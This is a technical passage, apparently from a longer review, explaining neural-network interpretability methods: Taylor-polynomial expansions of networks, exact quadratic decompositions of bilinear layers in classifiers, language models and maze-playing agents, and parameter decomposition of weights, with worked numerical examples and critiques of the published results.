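The constraint slows learning. It also pushes the network towards a linear function, since tanh(u) is almost equal to u when u is small. In one of the researchers' constrained networks, the weighted sums became even smaller in the deeper layers. Limiting the size of the weights wouldn't help with ReLUs, which have no Taylor expansion at zero.

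### How well the polynomials matched

To test the method, the researchers generated 500 noisy examples of $4x_1 - 3x_2x_3$ and trained two networks, one constrained and one unconstrained, each with three hidden layers of 100 neurons. The degree-3 polynomial closely matched the predictions of the constrained network but not those of the unconstrained one. Across ten constrained networks, the two largest average coefficients were those of $x_2x_3$ and $x_1$, the terms used to generate the data.

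A larger simulation varied the activation function and used up to seven hidden layers. The polynomials stayed close to the networks throughout. But only the networks with hyperbolic tangents learned the data satisfactorily, so the close match to the networks with sigmoids or softplus functions (a smooth version of the ReLU) is weak evidence that the method is useful.

The largest test used 581,012 plots of forest, each described by 54 variables. The network had to predict which of seven forest types grew there, and was right for 72% of the test plots. The researchers computed a polynomial for each type and checked how often the polynomials predicted the same type as the network:

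| Degree | Terms per polynomial | Agreement with the network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 99.34% |
| 2 | 1,540 | 99.34% |
| 3 | 29,260 | 95.31% |

A polynomial of degree 1 is a linear model, so this agreement means the network had learned an almost linear classifier, and the test hardly shows whether the method can capture interactions. Morala and colleagues attribute the drop at degree 3 to errors that grow faster outside the range where the expansion is accurate. The coefficients did reveal that the network had not learned the aspen class, which it never predicted. The polynomial for aspen had a negative coefficient for elevation, although aspen typically grows on high plains and mountains.

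### How quickly the polynomial grows

A general polynomial of degree Q in p inputs has

$$N_{p,Q} = \sum_{T=0}^{Q}\binom{p+T-1}{T} = \binom{p+Q}{Q}$$

coefficients. For images, this soon becomes unmanageable:

| Input | Values | Degree 2 | Degree 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 patch | 9 | 55 | 220 |
| 14×14 patch | 196 | 19,503 | 1,293,699 |
| 28×28 digit | 784 | 308,505 | 80,931,145 |
| 224×224 colour photograph | 150,528 | 11.3 billion | 568 trillion |

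A digit classifier with three hidden layers of 100 neurons has 99,710 weights and biases. Writing its ten outputs as degree-2 polynomials would take more than three million coefficients, so the explanation would be about thirty times as large as the network.

The method is therefore best suited to tabular data with a moderate number of variables. Morala and colleagues state it for fully connected networks and leave images to future work, because every pixel counts as a variable. Morala, Cifuentes and colleagues (2024), in *nn2poly*, a package for the statistical language R, still recommend the method for tabular data.

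In principle, the same substitutions would work for convolutions and average pooling, since both compute weighted sums. Shared filters would save effort, because the same polynomial applies at every position away from the border. For a neuron with a 3×3 receptive field, that polynomial has only 220 coefficients at degree 3, but the receptive field grows with each layer, and so does the number of coefficients. Max-pooling is harder to handle because it has no activation function to expand around zero.

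### Expanding around one input

Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *HOPE*, expand the whole network around a chosen reference input, which doesn't have to be a root point. Their method works backwards from the output, as in the usual calculation of gradients, but also passes back second, third and higher derivatives. For a chain of two functions, y = h(z) and z = g(x), the second derivative is

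$$\frac{d^2y}{dx^2} = \frac{d^2z}{dx^2}\,\frac{dy}{dz} + \left(\frac{dz}{dx}\right)^2\frac{d^2y}{dz^2}.$$

The coefficients of the Taylor polynomial are the derivatives at the reference input, divided by factorials. Xiao and colleagues trained a small network on the function $(x_1^2 + x_2)/2$ and expanded it to degree 2 at three reference inputs. After they dropped the small terms, the results were $0.55x_1^2 + 0.51x_2$, $0.53x_1^2 + 0.45x_2$ and $0.50x_1^2 + 0.48x_2$. One expansion describes the network only near its reference input, but agreement between several suggests that the formula holds over a wider range.

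However, the published rule for several intermediate values leaves out some terms. Suppose $z_1 = x$, $z_2 = x$ and $y = z_1z_2$. Then $y = x^2$, and its second derivative with respect to $x$ is 2. The rule gives 0 because it includes only the second derivatives of $y$ with respect to $z_1$ alone and $z_2$ alone, both of which are zero. The missing terms make no difference in a network with one hidden layer, where each hidden neuron contributes separately to the output, but they generally do with two or more. The paper reports close agreement for deep networks too, which is hard to reconcile with the rule, so the higher-order results need an independent check.

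For images, Xiao and colleagues compute only repeated derivatives with respect to the same pixel. At degree 3 this reduces the 80.9 million coefficients for a digit to 2,352 plus a constant, but the polynomial then contains no interactions between pixels.

Large weights are a problem here too, because they can make the higher-order terms too large to ignore. In a five-layer network with random weights, the tenth derivative was about 10⁻¹⁹ times the first for the smallest weights tested and about 10²¹ times the first for the largest.

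With ReLUs or max-pooling, the method yields only first-order terms. It passes the derivatives at a max-pooling layer to the neuron with the largest value, so the coefficients are just the gradient. For example, every Taylor polynomial of max(x, y) of first order or higher, expanded around (5, 4), is x, because the function equals x everywhere nearby. Evaluated at (4, 6), this polynomial gives 4, while the maximum is 6.

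At a tie, max(x, y) doesn't even have a first-order expansion. If we start at (1, 1) and change x by a small amount t, the maximum becomes 1 + t when t is positive but stays at 1 when t is negative. The slope is 1 on one side and 0 on the other, whereas a polynomial has the same slope on both sides of a point.

A polynomial can still approximate the maximum over a limited range if we fit it to the function instead of using derivatives at one point. When x and y differ by at most 1, a least-squares fit to the distance between them gives

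$$\max(x,y) \approx \frac{x+y}{2} + \frac{3}{32} + \frac{15}{32}(x-y)^2.$$

The largest error is about 0.09 and occurs at a tie. But at (5, 0), outside that range, the formula gives 14.3 instead of 5. So fitting removes the problem at ties, but it requires keeping the activations within known limits.

### Layers that are exactly quadratic

A bilinear layer avoids the approximation. Each hidden neuron computes two weighted sums of the same inputs and multiplies them. *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) proposes replacing the fully connected layers in existing designs with bilinear layers. Many language models already use gated layers, which differ only in applying a nonlinear function to one of the two sums before multiplying.

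If neuron a has the weight vectors $w_a$ and $v_a$, its output is

$$(w_a^\top x)(v_a^\top x) = x^\top w_a v_a^\top x.$$

To study an output such as the score for one digit, we take the weights $u_a$ with which that output combines the neurons. Together, these weights form an output direction. The output is then

$$\sum_a u_a (w_a^\top x)(v_a^\top x) = x^\top Q x, \qquad Q = \tfrac12\sum_a u_a\left(w_a v_a^\top + v_a w_a^\top\right).$$

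Averaging each matrix with its transpose makes Q symmetric without changing the output, because x appears on both sides. We can now use the eigenvector formula that Berkes and Wiskott applied to quadratic neurons. With eigenvectors $e_i$ of length 1 and eigenvalues $\lambda_i$,

$$x^\top Q x = \sum_i \lambda_i (e_i^\top x)^2.$$

For a small example, let the first neuron compute $(x_1 + 4x_2)\,x_1$ and the second $x_2 \cdot x_2$, and let the output add them. Then

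$$Q = \begin{pmatrix}1&2\\2&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&2\\2&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvalues are 3 and −1, and the eigenvectors point along (1, 1) and (1, −1). The output is therefore

$$x_1^2 + 4x_1x_2 + x_2^2 = \tfrac32(x_1+x_2)^2 - \tfrac12(x_1-x_2)^2.$$

At (2, 1), the two terms are 13.5 and −0.5, which add up to 13. The first term alone is a good approximation here, but not at (1, −1), where it is zero and the output is −2. If the output subtracted the second neuron instead of adding it, Q and its eigenvectors would change, so each output direction has its own decomposition.

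### Eigenvectors of a digit classifier

Pearce and colleagues trained small classifiers, each with one bilinear layer between two linear layers, on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. Since the linear layers don't raise the degree, the score for each class is an exact quadratic function of the 784 pixels, with up to 307,720 different coefficients. The same function can be written as a list of pictures (the eigenvectors), each with an eigenvalue, and only a small fraction of the eigenvalues were far from zero.

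For the digit 5, the two most important positive eigenvectors detected the horizontal stroke at the top in slightly different positions, and the next two detected the bottom of the digit. Negative eigenvectors often detected strokes that would make the image a different digit. The most important eigenvectors for clothing detected edges in particular places, such as the gap between trouser legs. Because each term squares its weighted sum, a pattern and its photographic negative have the same effect, which matters when interpreting pictures of eigenvectors.

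The patterns were fairly stable. When the researchers retrained the network, the most important eigenvectors had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9 with the earlier ones, where 1 means the same direction. Keeping only a handful of eigenvectors per digit barely reduced accuracy.

In one example, a badly drawn 5 activated the positive eigenvectors for 5, 6 and 8 about equally. The network classified it correctly because the negative eigenvectors lowered the score for 5 much less than the scores for 6 and 8. A heat map that allows only positive contributions would not show this difference.

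The eigenvectors also revealed overfitting. When the network was trained without added noise, some eigenvectors concentrated on isolated pixels near the border. Pearce and colleagues used the weights alone to construct a pattern from these pixels that made the network misclassify digits, although it changed only pixels that were active in fewer than 1% of the images. This is stronger evidence than the pictures because it shows that the eigenvectors can be used to predict how the network behaves on altered inputs.

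### Bilinear layers in language models

A language model has many layers, so it's less clear which output directions to study in the middle layers. Pearce and colleagues took them from sparse autoencoders, which are networks that learn to express each activation vector as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. The analysis therefore depends on data again, although the eigenvectors for a given direction still come from the weights.

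One example comes from a six-layer model trained on children's stories. After a word such as "not", one direction makes positive words like "good" more likely. Its strongest interactions pair a negation with a direction for negative words, so both have to be present. Only two eigenvalues stood out, 0.62 and −0.66. Their terms alone had a correlation of 0.66 with the direction's activation, or 0.76 where the direction was active. The researchers acknowledge that they picked this example.

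In three models with up to 335 million parameters, approximations using one eigenvector had an average correlation of about 0.65 with the activation of a dictionary direction, counting only inputs where the direction was active. With two eigenvectors, the correlation exceeded 0.75 for most directions. These figures depend heavily on how long the autoencoder has trained. In one comparison, sixteen times as much training raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59, while the reconstruction error fell only from 0.17 to 0.15. A low correlation may therefore reflect an undertrained dictionary rather than a complicated layer.

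Bilinear layers reduce performance only slightly. A six-layer model with SwiGLU, a widely used gated layer, needed 6% less training data to reach the same loss as one with bilinear layers, but the difference almost vanished when both models trained for the same length of time. Pearce and colleagues also converted an existing model with 1.1 billion parameters by gradually removing the nonlinear function from its gates. After training on 400 million tokens (words or pieces of words), its loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a model trained further without the change. This makes the method usable on existing models, but the converted model is a slightly different network from the original.

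The decomposition is exact only for a single layer. Each additional bilinear layer doubles the polynomial's degree, so a stack of ten can reach degree 1,024, and no formula like the eigenvector one simplifies a general polynomial of that degree.

### Bilinear convolutions in a maze

Oozeer, Erisken and Rigg (2024), in *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability*, adapted the idea to convolutional networks that play video games. They started from a simplified version of IMPALA, an architecture for training such agents. They replaced each convolution and its ReLU with two convolutions whose outputs are multiplied at each position, and changed the fully connected ReLU layer in the same way. On the easy levels of four games, the new network performed about as well as the ReLU version and sometimes better.

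A bilinear convolution applies the same quadratic function to every patch of its input. With 3×3 filters and 16 input channels, a patch has 144 values, so Q is a 144×144 matrix. Each eigenvector is itself a 3×3 filter with 16 channels, which the researchers call an eigenfilter. If $f_i * X$ is the result of sliding eigenfilter i over the activations X, the output is

$$\sum_i \lambda_i\,(f_i * X)^2,$$

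with the square taken separately at every position.

To choose an output direction, the researchers trained a probe, a linear classifier that reads the network's activations. In the maze game, a mouse looks for a piece of cheese, and the probe had to detect whether the cheese was at one particular position. Its training data were 2,000 mazes with cheese there and 2,000 mazes without any. The probe has a weight for every channel at every position, whereas an output direction for a convolution may only combine channels. Singular value decomposition separates the two by writing the table of weights as a sum of products. For two channels and three positions, it could look like this:

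$$\begin{pmatrix}2&0&4\\1&0&2\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The column and row determine how the channels are combined and where, respectively. Describing a real probe takes several such products. For the cheese probe, the largest product accounted for 30% of the variance in the weights, and it took 16 products to reach 90%.

For the channel combination in the largest product, the most important positive eigenfilter responded to many patterns in the maze but most strongly to the cheese. The most important negative eigenfilter reduced the response to the other patterns, so together they acted as a cheese detector. The agent may not rely much on this detector. Probes on the first, ordinary convolution scored 99.9 out of 100, while probes on the outputs of the bilinear convolutions alone scored between 0 and 69. The connections that skip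 these convolutions probably carry most of the information about the cheese.

Oozeer and colleagues then removed eigenfilters and let the agent play in 20 mazes. The agent failed with no eigenfilters in the bilinear convolutions, solved the mazes slowly with one per channel, and recovered its normal performance with two. Each channel multiplies just two weighted sums, so its symmetric matrix has at most two nonzero eigenvalues, and keeping both eigenfilters leaves the convolution unchanged. Keeping a single eigenvector for each action in the last fully connected bilinear layer preserved nearly all the agent's success, which is a more informative result. The researchers didn't report removing the cheese eigenfilters, which would have tested directly whether the agent uses them.

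Oozeer and colleagues left the network's three max-pooling layers unchanged and state that they do not address pooling. Because of these layers, the network as a whole is not a polynomial, and the decomposition applies only to each bilinear layer separately. They suggest comparing max-pooling with linear or quadratic pooling in future work. With average pooling, the whole network would be a polynomial if its other layers were bilinear or linear. Its six bilinear convolutions and one bilinear fully connected layer would allow a degree of up to 2⁷ = 128. The network would then have a simpler form, but its formula would still be unreadable.

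### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition splits a network's weights into components so that the network needs only a few of them on any input. It doesn't require a special architecture or a formula for the output. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* introduced the first version, which also aimed to make each component as simple as possible.

According to *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), that version uses gradients to estimate each component's importance for an input, adds up the few most important components, and runs the network again with only those weights. Training then adjusts the components until this reduced network's output matches the original's.

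These demands can determine which of several splits to use. The 2×2 identity matrix can be split into two matrices that each have a single 1 on the diagonal, or into two that project onto the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1). If the layer's inputs are always multiples of (1, 0) or (0, 1), the first split is better because each input needs only one component. For the input (3, 0), one diagonal matrix gives (3, 0) and the other gives zero, while the second split needs both of its components, which give (1.5, 1.5) and (1.5, −1.5). If the inputs were always multiples of (1, 1) or (1, −1), the second split would be better, so the choice depends on the data and can't be made from the weights alone.

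The first version was difficult to apply beyond toy models. The latest method, which Bushnaq and colleagues published in April 2026, saves memory by building components from smaller pieces. It splits each weight matrix into pieces of the form

$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^\top,$$

where $U_c$ and $V_c$ are vectors. Piece c computes the weighted sum $V_c^\top x$ and writes the result in the direction $U_c$. If the input is at a right angle to $V_c$, the piece contributes nothing. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, so they can represent more patterns than there are neurons. An additional matrix holds whatever the pieces fail to reproduce.

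Removing all the unnecessary pieces at once is too weak a test. Suppose two of them contribute 5 and −5 to the output. Removing both changes nothing, even though the network uses each of them. The stochastic method therefore removes random fractions of the pieces. Independent random fractions between 0 and 1 would change the output here by 1.67 on average. The new method searches for the most damaging combination. In this example, it removes one piece completely and keeps the other, which changes the output by 5. Training against the worst case makes it much harder for such cancelling pairs to remain.

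Bushnaq and colleagues compared their decomposition with transcoders, which replace a layer with a simpler function built from learned directions. Their method reproduced the language model's behaviour better for a given number of active parts, and the parts were about as easy to interpret. It was also less prone to feature splitting, where a larger dictionary divides one pattern into several narrower ones. In the attention layers, they found parts with a specific role, such as attending to the previous word, that were spread over several attention heads. They also used the decomposition to edit by hand the weights behind the model's predictions about emotions, and the model's behaviour changed as intended. These results are promising, but the researchers tested their own method on one small model and describe the edit as a proof of concept.

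They also state that parameter decomposition can easily be applied to any architecture. But the earlier applications they mention are to toy models, a transformer trained on an artificial task, and a single layer of the language model GPT-2 small. No one seems to have published an application to a convolutional image classifier.

Splitting a convolution's weights would be algebraically straightforward, because one can arrange its filters as a matrix with a row for each output channel and a column for each value in a patch. A piece $U_cV_c^\top$ then detects one pattern in the patch and writes to a combination of channels. Like the filter, the piece would act at every position, but the network's output might depend on it where the image shows a mast and not where it shows a tree trunk. Language models pose the same difficulty, since they also reuse their weights at every word.

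Pooling layers have no weights to split, but they affect which pieces of the network's weights are necessary. Suppose a max-pooling window contains 4 and 3, and one piece of the weights lowers the second value by 2. Removing that piece would change the 3 to a 5 and raise the output from 4 to 5. The piece is therefore necessary, even though it affects only a value that the pooling layer discards. Gradient times input would assign that value a contribution of zero.
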